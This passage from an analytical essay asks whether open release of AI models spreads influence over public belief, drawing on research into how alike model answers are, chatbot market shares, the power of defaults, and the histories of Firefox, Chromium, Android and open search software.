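Post-training then makes the preferences much stronger. Developers of chatbots use similar methods, usually starting with fine-tuning on sample answers. Parikh traced this in OLMo, a model whose developer publishes its intermediate versions. Before fine-tuning, 23% of its answers matched the most popular answer among the 105 models, and afterwards 54% did. Later stages changed little. Many developers also train with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human raters. Jiang and colleagues found that these scores were less reliable for answers that people rated about equally good, so training can favour one answer over others that people like about as much.

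Barmettler thinks post-training explains the political similarity too, because Chinese and Western models gave similar answers in German. This similarity is weak evidence against a role for pretraining, since both groups of developers may well pretrain on much of the same German text.

Developers also train their models on answers from other developers' models, which can spread patterns from closed models to open ones and back. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be why DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o are so alike, but did not test it.

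Such habits may spread through training data, as one word in OLMo's data suggests. When Parikh asked models to pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". OLMo never chose it in 199 attempts before fine-tuning, but afterwards it was OLMo's most common answer. The fine-tuning data included artificial examples of a tool for returning random words, which returned "serendipity" most often. This is only a correlation, but Parikh could not have found it if the developer had kept the data secret.

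If copying is an important cause, it is harder to separate influence that a developer can steer from similarity that nobody planned. A developer could shift the answers of other developers' models if many of them train on its model's answers, as the experiment with R1's stock answers about Taiwan showed on a small scale. But it would have much less control over those models than over its own assistant, because it can't choose which answers others collect.

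### Whether modification restores variety

Fine-tuning can increase variety as well as reduce it. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) confirm that the usual method narrows a model's range, but they also present a variant that widens it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's variety to bring it closer to that of the training examples. In *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025), a model answering as 929 different people produced only 19 distinct combinations of beliefs. After fine-tuning on a small sample of real people's answers, it produced at least 200, compared with 340 among the people themselves.

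So a hundred newspapers that each fine-tuned an open model on their own archive might well have more varied assistants than a hundred that rented closed models. These experiments don't test that, because they measure the range of answers from one model rather than the differences between models that separate organisations have modified for their own purposes.

A closed model can also give varied answers if its owner wants it to. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models with 15,000 people in five countries. The models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences and rarely expressed traditional values. Only 15% of ordinary sets of four answers from one model included a traditional one, but 60% did when the researchers asked for diverse values. Diverse answers from one model were also better for teaching other models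 varied preferences than ordinary answers from all 21. As in the example of the country where one company gives a hundred different answers, the owner could withdraw this variety at any time.

### How many voices a hundred owners provide

Statisticians have a formula for how much independent information a group provides. If *n* sources have errors with an average correlation of *r*, then

effective number of sources = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

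The effective number of independent models in a group of *n* is *n* if the models are uncorrelated and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. Kohli (2026) applied this measure in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* to nine models from seven developers that judged whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Human annotators scored 5.8 on the same measure. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

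In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. For human forecasters, the paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. The table applies the formula to 0.77 for models and 0.2, the midpoint of the cited range, for people.

| Sources | Correlation of errors | Nine sources are worth | A hundred are worth |
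|---|---|---|---|
| Models judging sentences (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Models forecasting events (Spiro) | 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| People forecasting events (Spiro) | 0.20 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

By Kohli's figures, a hundred owners are equivalent to about two or three independent sources. But people aren't fully independent of each other either. In the results of Kohli, Spiro and Parikh, models provide roughly a quarter to two fifths as much variety as people do on the same kind of task. No comparable figure exists for political opinions, where there is often no error to measure and the Swiss results depend heavily on the type of question.

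In case B, four organisations with independent models switch to one open model. If the four models already gave nearly the same answers, the public loses little variety. But the switch still lets one developer influence all four assistants, which it could not do before.

Almost all these studies measure what models produce, not what people come to believe. Spiro tested for an effect on people using 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Forecasters moved towards the models' predictions, but no more than their general movement towards the correct answer would explain. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, so less expert users could still be affected. Before ChatGPT existed, forecasters' errors followed much the same pattern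 across five subject areas as the models' errors do, so the models may have learned some of their shared mistakes from people.

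## How defaults decide which assistants the public uses

The third premise of the argument for open release is that modified versions of a model reach an audience. Few people choose a model. They open an app or press a button on a phone, and the company behind it has already picked the model. Whether a newspaper's or a medical association's version reaches anyone therefore depends on which assistants people open and how they came to open them.

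### News from chatbots

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its annual Digital News Report, found that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call a chatbot their main source of news. Use falls with age, from 17% in the youngest group to 5% in the oldest. It is also highest among the most intensive news consumers, 18% of whom use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of those who get news once a day.

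That last pattern matters for attention share, because people with many sources give each one less attention. As a rough guess, suppose the 1% who rely mainly on chatbots give them half their news attention, and the other 9% give them a tenth. Chatbots would then have 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 0.1, or 1.4%, of all attention to news. The BBC alone had 25% in Britain in Kennedy and Prat's data.

In the same survey, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through to the original source from a chatbot, against 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. The 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, and only 9% of people in those 27 countries use chatbots for news. Nearly half of those users therefore say they click through regularly, although people tend to overstate such habits. The 4% doesn't show that almost nobody clicks through, as The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots,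 but trust remains low* (2026) concludes.

News is a narrow category, and someone who asks an assistant whether conscription works may not think of the question as news. In *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, the marketing firm Graphite tried to measure information-seeking more broadly. It used OpenAI's finding that about 52% of ChatGPT prompts are requests for information or advice, and estimated that there were 28% as many sessions of this kind as visits to search engines. That figure includes requests for help with a household budget. Graphite also discloses that it profits from companies' interest in AI search.

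People also read AI answers without opening a chatbot. Google puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, found them on nearly four in ten American searches. The Reuters Institute notes that Google restricts the summaries for breaking news but shows them for background questions, which would include most questions about conscription.

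### Users, visits and sessions

Estimates of ChatGPT's market share range from under 50% to over 80%. Sensor Tower (2026), which tracks apps and websites, reported in June that ChatGPT's share of users fell below 50% for the first time in March. Nolan's *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (2026) puts that share at 46.4% by the end of May. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) puts ChatGPT's share of activity on six chatbots at more than 81% in September.

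Sensor Tower counts people, merging a brand's app users with its web visitors so that a person who uses ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop counts once (*State of Web 2026*). A person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini, however, seems to count once for each. The American Bazaar (2026) gives Sensor Tower's monthly figures as over 1.1 billion users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Dividing each figure by that assistant's market share gives about 2.4 billion, as one would expect if Sensor Tower added up all the assistants' users without removing the overlap. Ofcom's share of references works in much the same way.

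Graphite counts sessions, so someone who opens ChatGPT thirty times a day adds thirty. Most of ChatGPT's lead on this measure comes from phones. It had 56.6% of web visits in October, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). Both companies use Similarweb's data, so subtracting September's web visits from Graphite's totals gives a rough figure for app sessions, of which ChatGPT had about 84%. Graphite checked Similarweb's web estimates against real traffic for eight sites, but it couldn't check the app estimates, which determine the result.

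| What the estimate counts | Period | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users (Sensor Tower) | End of May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | 0.30–0.31 |
| Web visits (Momentic) | October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 0.40 |
| Web and app sessions (Graphite) | September 2026 | Over 81% | Under 10% | Under 10% | 0.66–0.68 |

The effective number of assistants is a little over three by the first measure and about one and a half by the last.

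Attention share differs from both. Suppose Ann opens ChatGPT 20 times a week and uses nothing else, Ben opens ChatGPT eight times and Gemini twice, and Cem opens only Gemini, five times. Each assistant has two users, so ChatGPT has 50% by Sensor Tower's method. It has 28 of the 35 sessions, or 80%. Its attention share is the average of its share of each person's use (100%, 80% and 0%), which is 60%. Sessions exaggerate ChatGPT's position because Ann uses it so heavily but has only one vote.

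The user count is probably closer to the real market. An assistant's share of attention can't exceed the fraction of assistant users it reaches, so for ChatGPT to have an 81% share, its 1.1 billion users would have to be at least 81% of everyone who uses an assistant. That would mean at most about 1.36 billion people use assistants, and that they use 1.75 each a month on average, which is possible but seems high. But the user count likely understates ChatGPT's share, because Sensor Tower counts someone who tried Gemini once in May the same as someone who consulted ChatGPT daily. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* reports that ChatGPT's app users spent about 17 minutes a day in the app and Gemini's about 11.

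None of these figures properly covers the use of assistants built into other products. Momentic points out that counts of web visits leave out the use of Gemini on Android phones, Copilot in Windows, and Meta AI in Meta's own apps.

### Where open models stand

The three leading assistants in the table all run on closed models. Open models have a much larger share of the market where software companies buy model output to build into their products.

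*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates from OpenRouter traffic that closed models have 80% of use and 95% of revenue. Closed models there cost about six times as much as open ones. The best open models typically matched the best closed ones on standard tests within three to six months. Customers often chose a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and scored higher, and moving those customers to the better open model would have cut average prices by over 70%.

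Nagle and Yue suggest switching costs, trust in familiar brands and reluctance to use foreign models as possible reasons, but couldn't separate their effects. A model can also have merits that standard tests don't measure. Still, the users in the study had signed up to a service designed for switching between models, and Nagle says in an MIT Sloan article that they are more willing than most to use open models.

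The 80% figure is now out of date for this kind of traffic. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., 2025) found that open models had reached about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. At Vercel, which routes requests from apps to models, open models' share rose from 11% in April 2026 to 36% in July, according to Vercel's August report, *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). In August they reached 56% of tokens but only 14% of estimated spending (Vaughan-Nichols, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, 2026).

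Most of this growth has little to do with what the public reads. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that agents, programs that work through a task by themselves, sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens by November 2026, up from 19% the previous December. An agent may reread its own work dozens of times while fixing one piece of software.

### What people use open models for

Aubakirova and colleagues also sorted OpenRouter's traffic by subject. About 52% of the tokens that open models handled in 2025 went to roleplay, meaning interactive stories, games and conversations with invented characters. Another 15–20% went to programming. Open models suit roleplay partly because they often have looser content filters.

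The study has no category for politics and groups factual questions about the news with encyclopaedic questions under general knowledge. General knowledge, translation, education and everything else share the remaining 30% or so, so news and politics are a small part of the total. The figures come from automatic labels on a sample of about 0.25% of requests, from customers who had agreed to share data. They also exclude models that people run on their own computers, where private political questions might be more likely.

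Several consumer products have put open models in front of a large public:

- **DeepSeek's own app** runs on the models the company releases. It had 3.5% of web visits to the seven assistants that Momentic tracks in October 2026, but 32.1% in Russia and 73.2% in China the month before. China's most popular assistants, such as Doubao, are not among the seven.
- **Meta AI**, the assistant in WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, ran on Llama 3 when Meta expanded it in 2024.
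- **WeChat**, China's main messaging app, began testing search answers from DeepSeek's R1 in February 2025.
- **Perplexity**, the search company that retrained R1, has also built its own answering model on Llama.

The first two are developers distributing their own models, so neither adds a party that gained influence by modifying someone else's. DeepSeek's app does give the public answers from an additional developer, particularly in Russia and China, where OpenAI doesn't officially offer ChatGPT. Tencent, which owns WeChat, fits the argument for dispersal better because it could alter another company's model for its own users, but it already had more than a billion users. Perplexity, the best-known modifier of the four, started without an audience and had 0.8% of the web visits.

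Smaller apps can change models without their users noticing. In July 2026 DeepSeek's share of the tokens from personal-assistant apps on Vercel's service more than tripled in a month, while Google's fell by more than half. Vercel says switching takes one line of code. Users presumably kept opening the same apps, so the apps' owners decided whose model answered them.

### Why people keep a default

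People may keep a default because changing it takes effort, because they never think about it, or because they believe, perhaps correctly, that the alternatives are worse. A list of alternatives helps people who would switch if it were easy, but not those who wrongly think the alternatives are bad.

A simple model shows how much power a default can give its owner. Suppose a fraction *i* of people keep whatever assistant they get, and a fraction *d* of the others would choose assistant X. Then

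X's share as the default = *i* + (1 − *i*)*d*

X's share otherwise = (1 − *i*)*d*.

Making an assistant the default raises its share of users by *i*, the fraction of people who never change the setting. For example, if half of people never change it and 30% of the rest prefer assistant X, then X has 65% of users when it is the default and 15% when it isn't. Whoever controls the setting can switch half of users to or from X in a day, even if nobody's opinion of X has changed.

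Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) tested the explanations in a field experiment with American desktop users, *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. They tried three main changes on people who used Google:

- **Making people choose.** When users had to pick a search engine, the market share of Microsoft's Bing rose by only 1.1 percentage points. The effort of switching therefore explains little of Google's lead.
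- **Paying people to try Bing.** After two weeks, users who had accepted the payment thought better of Bing than before, and 33% preferred to carry on with it.
- **Changing the default to Bing.** Many users never changed it back, which suggests that they weren't paying attention to the setting.

The researchers estimate that correcting beliefs and removing both switching costs and inattention would raise Bing's share by 15 percentage points. That would still leave Google far ahead, so much of its lead probably reflects real preference. The experiment covered desktop computers, and people may be less likely to change defaults on phones, where settings are harder to find.

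The results fit the record of choice screens, which make phone users pick a search engine from a list. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2023) found in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* that such measures cut Google's share by less than one percentage point in Europe but by more than ten in Russia, where people already knew a strong local rival, Yandex. A choice screen for assistants would probably do little for a medical association's chatbot that nobody had tried, because people tend to pick names they know.

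### *US v. Google*

In the American government's case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, largely by paying for exclusive default positions. Google paid phone makers, browser companies and others $26.3 billion for those positions in 2021. About half of all American searches went through the defaults covered by those contracts.

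Two figures suggest how much defaults matter. Bing had about 80% of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, but only a small share elsewhere. People who stay with Edge may like Microsoft's products more than most, so this comparison may exaggerate the effect. In 2020, Google projected that it would lose 60% to 80% of its searches on Apple devices if it stopped being the default there. If Google had about 95% of searches on Apple devices, the projection implies that *i* is between 0.57 and 0.76. Google made this forecast while deciding how much a contract was worth, and the experiment with Bing gives some reason to think the forecast was too high.

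When the court decided on remedies in September 2025, Mehta wrote that AI assistants had changed the course of the case, because people were using them for information they once got from search engines and their developers had the money to compete with Google. He refused to order choice screens or make Google sell its Chrome browser. But he extended the ban on exclusive contracts to the Gemini app, so that Google couldn't secure a lead in assistants the way it had in search.

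The court still allows Google to pay to be the default, partly because distributors such as Mozilla depend on the money. But Google must renegotiate default contracts every year, and it can't stop a partner from also offering a rival's assistant. These limits are aimed at deals like Google's with Samsung. A Google executive testified in 2025 that the company was paying Samsung every month to install Gemini on Samsung phones. Both sides appealed the ruling in early 2026.

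Annual contracts let a phone maker change its default assistant more often, but only a company with a great deal of money can bid to be the default. A free model saves a small organisation the cost of training one, but the organisation still can't afford to make its assistant the one that opens from the button on the side of a phone.

### Assistants built into phones and messaging apps

Evidence on age hints that defaults already shape who uses which assistant. The Pew Research Center asked American adults in February which chatbots they ever use (*ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*, 2026).

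| Assistant | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65 and over | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 61% | 19% | 3.2 |
| Gemini | 30% | 11% | 2.7 |
| Copilot | 17% | 10% | 1.7 |
| Meta AI | 14% | 10% | 1.4 |

Older people are less than half as likely as younger people to use the assistants they have to seek out. The gap is much smaller for Copilot and Meta AI, which people mostly come across inside Windows, Office, WhatsApp or Facebook. Older people may be using the assistants built into software they already use. However, some of these differences are too small to be statistically reliable, and older workers may use Copilot because their employer bought it.

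Copilot also shows the limits of a default. Microsoft has put it in Windows, the world's main desktop operating system, but it has fewer than half as many American users as ChatGPT. Between March and June 2026, its American web visits roughly doubled, but about two thirds of the visitors left without going further. Momentic suggests that Microsoft was sending people to the site from another product, so a default can apparently produce visits from people who never wanted an assistant.

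Meta AI has a stronger position, since people can reach it without leaving a conversation. Meta said in 2025 that a billion people used it each month across its apps. Sensor Tower's total of 2.4 billion users excludes them, and adding them would give Meta about 30% of the market and cut ChatGPT's share to roughly a third. Meta's figure probably includes people who tapped the button by accident, but it is also misleading to leave out all billion users.

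In October 2025, Meta announced new terms that would bar general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's business service from January 2026. OpenAI said more than 50 million people used ChatGPT through WhatsApp, but it withdrew from the service. Meta argued that it had built the service for companies to talk to customers, and that people could find other assistants in app stores. In December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms while an investigation continued. The European Commission opened its own case that month and told Meta in February 2026 that it intended to impose similar interim measures.

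The terms restricted chatbots by their purpose, regardless of which model they ran on. They would have shut out both OpenAI and a civic group running a carefully modified copy of Meta's own Llama.

Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that Google's Gemini would be the basis for the next generation of Apple's models, including those behind a new version of Siri. Apple would run these models on its devices and its own servers. Google is therefore in much the same position as the developer of an open base model, with Apple both modifying the model and distributing it. Nobody outside the companies has measured how much of Gemini's stance passes through to iPhone owners. Apple could have started from a free model, but by choosing Gemini it gave the developer of the second most popular assistant a way to reach many more people.

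### Whether assistants are easier to leave than search engines

ChatGPT came to lead the market without being anyone's default, which is a good reason to doubt that defaults will decide this market as they did search. Its share of web visits then fell from over 78% in August 2025 to 53.7% in May 2026. Claude's share rose from 2.3% to 11.7% in the year to October 2026, although its developer, Anthropic, owns no phone or operating system. The American Bazaar cites Sensor Tower's finding that people are increasingly willing to switch assistants. Some leave on principle. *The end of the AI honeymoon?* (Hale, 2026) describes a spike in people deleting ChatGPT after OpenAI made a defence deal.

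However, ChatGPT lost share mostly because its rivals gained visits, rather than because people left it. Its web visits stayed between 5.35 and 6.17 billion in every month from July 2025 to October 2026, while the total for all seven assistants grew from 7.3 to 10.7 billion. Some of the rivals' new visits probably came from people who kept using ChatGPT too. That is good for pluralism in one respect, since someone who uses two assistants can compare their answers. But it doesn't show that people would abandon an assistant whose answers on conscription had quietly changed, because they would first have to notice the change.

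Switching assistants may also get harder, because one that has stored two years of someone's conversations is more useful to that person than a new one. Search engines never gave people quite as strong a reason to stay.

Even when people switch assistants, they have rarely switched to modified open models. The share that ChatGPT lost went almost entirely to Gemini and Claude. DeepSeek had 12.1% of web visits in February 2025, just after R1 made it famous, and has mostly had 3–4% since. Perplexity's visits fell by 60% in the year to October 2026, though a larger part of its audience uses the app. The third premise therefore holds mainly for modifiers that already have an audience, such as Tencent, or that can persuade a company that has one to adopt their version.

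## What happened when browsers, phones and search software were opened

Open-weight language models are only a few years old, so it's too early to tell who will end up with influence over them. Open-source browsers, phone software and search software have been around much longer, and their outcomes are known. In all three cases, open code helped newcomers build products but did less to weaken the leading company, which usually still paid for most of the engineering or controlled how the software reached users.

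### Netscape and Firefox

Netscape Navigator was the leading browser of the mid-1990s, but it lost its lead after Microsoft began giving away Internet Explorer with Windows. In September 1997 a sign outside Netscape's offices still showed Netscape with 72% of the market and Microsoft with 18%. By 2001 Internet Explorer had over 90%.

Netscape announced in January 1998 that it would publish the source code of its next browser. It described the decision as a way to draw on the creativity of thousands of outside programmers, in a press release reprinted in *Anyone remember this?* (Baker, 2008). The Mozilla project took over the code. According to Mozilla's own history, volunteers were adding features and helping to manage the project within a year, and people went on to build several different browsers from the code.

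None of this saved Netscape. The programmers rewrote much of the code, and the first version to become widely used, Firefox 1.0, came out in November 2004, nearly seven years after the announcement. Microsoft had barely improved Internet Explorer since 2001, which helped Firefox reach almost a third of desktop use by the start of 2010. The table shows desktop shares from StatCounter, which counts page views on a large sample of websites, and the HHI calculated from those shares.

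| Date | Microsoft | Firefox | Chrome | Safari | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | 65.4% | 27.0% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 0.50 |
| January 2010 | 55.3% | 31.6% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 0.41 |
| July 2012 | 32.0% | 23.7% | 33.8% | 7.1% | 0.28 |
| October 2019 | 9.0% | 9.3% | 68.9% | 8.7% | 0.50 |
| September 2026 | 14.6% | 6.0% | 65.7% | 7.7% | 0.46 |

Firefox is probably the best historical example for people who think open release disperses influence, because code from Netscape, a failing company, helped to break Internet Explorer's near-monopoly. But the code did this mainly by giving Internet Explorer one strong rival. Nearly everyone who switched to Firefox downloaded the same version from the same organisation, and few people ever used the many other browsers built from Netscape's code.

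Concentration then returned to its old level, with Google in Microsoft's place. Google's browser, Chrome, is itself built mostly from open code.

### One engine under many browsers

A browser's engine turns a web page's code into what appears on the screen. Volunteers from the KDE project wrote an engine called KHTML for their browser, Konqueror. Apple copied KHTML in 2002, partly because it was small and tidy, and developed it into WebKit, the engine of Safari. Google used WebKit for Chrome in 2008 and published most of Chrome's code as Chromium. In 2013 Google split off its own version of WebKit, called Blink.

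The software that displays most of the web descends from KDE's engine, yet KDE has almost no say over how that software works. Apple and Google rewrote so much of the code that little of the volunteers' influence remained. Being the first to publish widely copied code evidently doesn't guarantee lasting influence. Apple and Google were able to take over because each could pay a large team for years.

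Two of Google's rivals then gave up their own browser engines for Chromium. Opera switched in 2013, and Microsoft announced in 2018 that it would do the same, releasing its rebuilt Edge browser in January 2020. Samsung Internet, Brave, Vivaldi and many smaller browsers also use Chromium. Sreekanta (2025) writes in *Announcing Supporters of Chromium-based Browsers* that hundreds of projects use it, but these include household electronics from LG and the terminals that Bloomberg rents to traders.

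The four largest Chromium brands had 76% of browser use across all devices in September 2026: Chrome had 65.6%, Edge 6.3%, Samsung Internet 2.5% and Opera 1.6%. Google's engine had a somewhat smaller share, because Chrome on iPhones runs on Apple's WebKit. Firefox had 2.9%.

On desktop computers, Chrome, Edge and Opera had a combined share of 82.3%. Counting each brand separately gives an HHI of 0.46, or an effective number of just over two browsers. Crediting all three to Google, which assumes complete pass-through, gives 0.69, or about one and a half. The browser market is close to hypothetical case C, in which the market leader publishes the base that others adopt. It also resembles case B, because Opera and Microsoft gave up their own engines for the shared one.

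Google made about 94% of the contributions to Chromium in 2024, according to Sreekanta, who works on the project at Google. Maintenance alone, including thousands of servers that constantly test the code, costs the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Meta, Microsoft and Opera have pledged money to a shared fund that the Linux Foundation runs.

Microsoft was slow to become a major contributor. Kardell (2024), in *Igalia*, notes that in 2019 the consultancy Igalia contributed more than Microsoft. By 2025, Microsoft accounted for 45.7% of the contributions from outside Google, and Igalia accounted for 19.9%, according to Igalia's *Doing Our Share for the Web in 2025* (2026). If Google's share was still about 94%, Microsoft's was under 3% of the total. Contributions range from one-line corrections to whole new features, so these percentages are only a rough guide to who decides what.

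Chromium still let Microsoft reach the public through its own search engine while Google paid for most of the browser engine. Most Edge users search with Bing, the default. Brave, which is also built on Chromium, offers its own search engine too, and it blocks ads by default, which Google has an obvious reason not to do because it sells ads.

Browsers built on Chromium display web pages almost identically, but each browser's maker chooses the default search engine and the news on the opening page. Those choices probably matter more for public belief than the shared code that displays the pages. How much of the original developer's influence carries over to these browsers therefore depends on what one measures, as it does with language models.

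### The dispute over Manifest V3

A dispute over browser extensions shows how much control the makers of other Chromium browsers have when Google changes something they want to keep. Extensions are small programs that users add to a browser, and ad blockers are among the most popular. Each extension has a manifest, a file that lists what it may do. In 2018, Google announced a new version of the extension system, called Manifest V3.

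*Privacy vs. Profit* (Lukic and Papadopoulos, 2026) explains how Manifest V3 changed ad blocking. Under Manifest V2, an ad blocker could examine each request before the browser sent it and stop those that led to ads. Under Manifest V3, the ad blocker gives the browser a list of rules in advance and the browser does the blocking. The paper puts the limit at 30,000 rules per extension, less than half the number in EasyList, a list that many ad blockers start from. The browser also shuts down an extension's background program after 30 seconds without activity.

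Google said the change would protect users from malicious extensions and make Chrome faster. Critics pointed out that Google earns its money from advertising. The digital rights group EFF (2021) published protests from extension developers, including NoScript's developer, who called it the worst such change in 16 years. Lukic and Papadopoulos say outsiders can't determine Google's motive because they can't see how it made the decision.

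Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline* shows that Chrome dropped Manifest V2 extensions gradually. Chrome began warning users in June 2024, disabled the extensions for everyone in July 2025 and removed the last of them from its store on August 31, 2026. By June 2026 Google was also deleting the supporting code from Chromium, which affected other browsers built on it. According to Neowin's *Google Chrome is killing all uBlock Origin bypasses*, the Google engineer Devlin Cronin said other browsers were free to continue supporting the old system. But Google would not keep the code behind a switch that would have let other companies easily turn it back on.

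| Browser | What its maker did about Manifest V2 |
|---|---|
| Edge | Began turning it off for consumers in August 2026, aiming to finish by the end of the year, with businesses to follow in early 2027 |
| Opera | Said in June 2026 that it would keep support for as long as "technically reasonable", but closed its store to new Manifest V2 extensions |
| Vivaldi | Promised support only for as long as the code remained in Chromium |
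| Brave | Hosts four extensions itself: AdGuard, NoScript, uBlock Origin and uMatrix |
| Firefox | Supports both systems |

Brave had the strongest reason to resist, since it sells itself on privacy. gHacks' *Brave confirms it will support Manifest V2 extensions like uBlock Origin* reports that Brave's chief executive, Brendan Eich, once said the company could put the deleted code back "at higher maintenance cost". But saving the whole system was too much work. In Brave's *Some extensions suddenly turned off because they are "no longer supported"*, a staff member explains that Brave would have to restore the code with every new version of Chromium and doesn't have enough developers to do so. Supporting four extensions was manageable, though still a lot of work.

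Microsoft could surely have afforded to do more. It kept the old extension system in Edge for about 17 months longer than Google kept it in Chrome, then dropped it too. Microsoft (2026) said it did so because 95% of the most popular old extensions in its store had already moved to Manifest V3. Only 58 of the rest had any meaningful use, and all but three of those had a newer alternative. The decision may have been sensible rather than a sign of dependence on Google, but extension developers had moved largely because Google, whose Chrome browser had two thirds of all users, left them no choice.

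Even Firefox, which has its own engine, adopted Manifest V3. Mozilla said the combined share of Chromium browsers would make it a de facto standard. Mozilla also kept the older system, which it could do without restoring anything Google had deleted.

Users seem to have lost less than the critics feared. Lukic and Papadopoulos compared old and new versions of four ad blockers on 924 websites and found no significant fall in the number of ads blocked. The new versions blocked about 1.8 more trackers per site but left more empty boxes where ads had been. The experiment tested the ad blockers' default behavior, so it doesn't measure which features were lost to users who write their own detailed rules.

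The dispute is therefore weak evidence that Google harmed the public, but good evidence about who controls Chromium. Other companies easily kept the features they had added themselves. Vivaldi's *Manifest v3 update* says this of its built-in ad blocker, and Brave's was also unaffected. But these companies couldn't easily keep a large feature that Google no longer wanted to maintain.

### How Google's payments support Firefox

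Firefox is the main desktop alternative to Chromium that doesn't belong to a company selling computers, but most of its funding comes from Google, which pays Mozilla to be the default search engine. In December 2011, shortly after Chrome overtook Firefox worldwide, the two companies renewed the deal for at least three years, according to Talking Points Memo's *Google and Mozilla Renew ‘Lucrative’ Firefox Deal For 3+ Yrs* (2011). Mozilla sold the American default to Yahoo from late 2014, then returned to Google in 2017.

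Mozilla's chief financial officer, Eric Muhlheim, testified in 2025 that Firefox brought in about 90% of Mozilla's revenue and that about 85% of that came from Google. Mozilla reports $658.5 million in Firefox-related income for 2024, so Google's payments would be well over $500 million. Mozilla has about $1.4 billion in reserves and planned to spend about $650 million in 2026, so it could operate for roughly two years with no income.

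Mozilla has tried to find other sources of money, but its income from subscriptions and advertising fell in 2023 while its expenses rose by $71 million to $496 million, according to gHacks' *Firefox-maker Mozilla's boosted revenue significantly in 2023* (2024). Nothing suggests that Google tells Mozilla how to design its browser, and Mozilla's decision to keep Manifest V2 is some evidence that it doesn't. Free code means that Mozilla doesn't depend on another company's engine, but it still needs money to pay its programmers, so Google could put the largest independent browser in serious trouble by not renewing a contract.

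### Android with and without Google

Google has published the core of its phone operating system, Android, since 2008, and any phone maker may use and change it for free. But people also expect a phone to have a well-stocked app store, maps and the background services that many apps need to work. Google licenses its versions of these separately, and only to phone makers that agree to its terms.

In July 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over those terms. It found that Google had broken competition law in three ways:

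- It required phone makers that wanted its app store, the Play Store, to install Google Search and Chrome as well.
- It paid some large phone makers and mobile networks to install no other search app.
- It refused to license its apps to companies that sold even one device running a version of Android it hadn't approved.

The Play Store mattered because it accounted for more than 90% of app downloads on Android devices outside China. The Commission also compared phones with different default search engines. In 2016, Google handled over 95% of searches on Android phones, where it was preinstalled, and less than 25% on Windows phones, which came with Bing. As with the figures for Edge, the kind of people who chose Microsoft's product may explain part of the difference.

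The EU's General Court upheld most of the decision in 2022 and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. It rejected the finding about payments for exclusivity because the Commission hadn't adequately shown that they harmed competition.

Versions of Android without Google's apps have had very different results. The Commission found that Google's terms had kept large phone makers from using Amazon's version, Fire OS. Amazon released its own phone in 2014, took a $170 million charge on it within months and stopped selling it the next year. Its cheap tablets, which run the same software, did much better. They are mainly for watching and reading what Amazon sells, so customers needed Google's store less.

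In China, where Google's apps are largely unavailable and phone makers run their own app stores, hundreds of millions of people use Android without Google. Huawei was one of the most successful of these phone makers, and in 2019 it was also selling many phones abroad. That May, the American government restricted trade with Huawei, and Google could no longer license its apps for new Huawei phones. Huawei could still use the free part of Android, but its sales outside China collapsed. The loss of Google's apps was only part of the cause, because American restrictions on Huawei's chip supply also hurt sales from 2020.

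Android's free code was therefore enough for companies that had their own app store or sold phones in a country without Google's. It wasn't enough elsewhere, even for companies as large as Amazon and Huawei. Small volunteer-made versions such as LineageOS and GrapheneOS give their users real independence from Google, but most of those users are enthusiasts.

Google has also made Android's development less open. Since 2025 it has done the work in private and published the code when a version is finished, so outsiders have less chance to see or influence changes in advance.

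### Search software without an index

A search engine needs software that collects and ranks web pages. It also needs an index, which is a huge stored catalogue of what those pages contain, and records of which results people clicked, which help improve the ranking. It also needs users. Programmers have made good search software free, but the rest has been much harder to share.

Doug Cutting wrote Lucene, a program for searching text, in 1999 and soon made it open source. It now powers the search boxes of many websites and companies. In 2002 he and Mike Cafarella started Nutch, intended as an open alternative to commercial web search. A demonstration the next year covered 100 million pages, but Nutch never led to a major public search engine. Its most successful product was Hadoop, a system for processing data on many computers at once, which large internet companies adopted for their own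 purposes.

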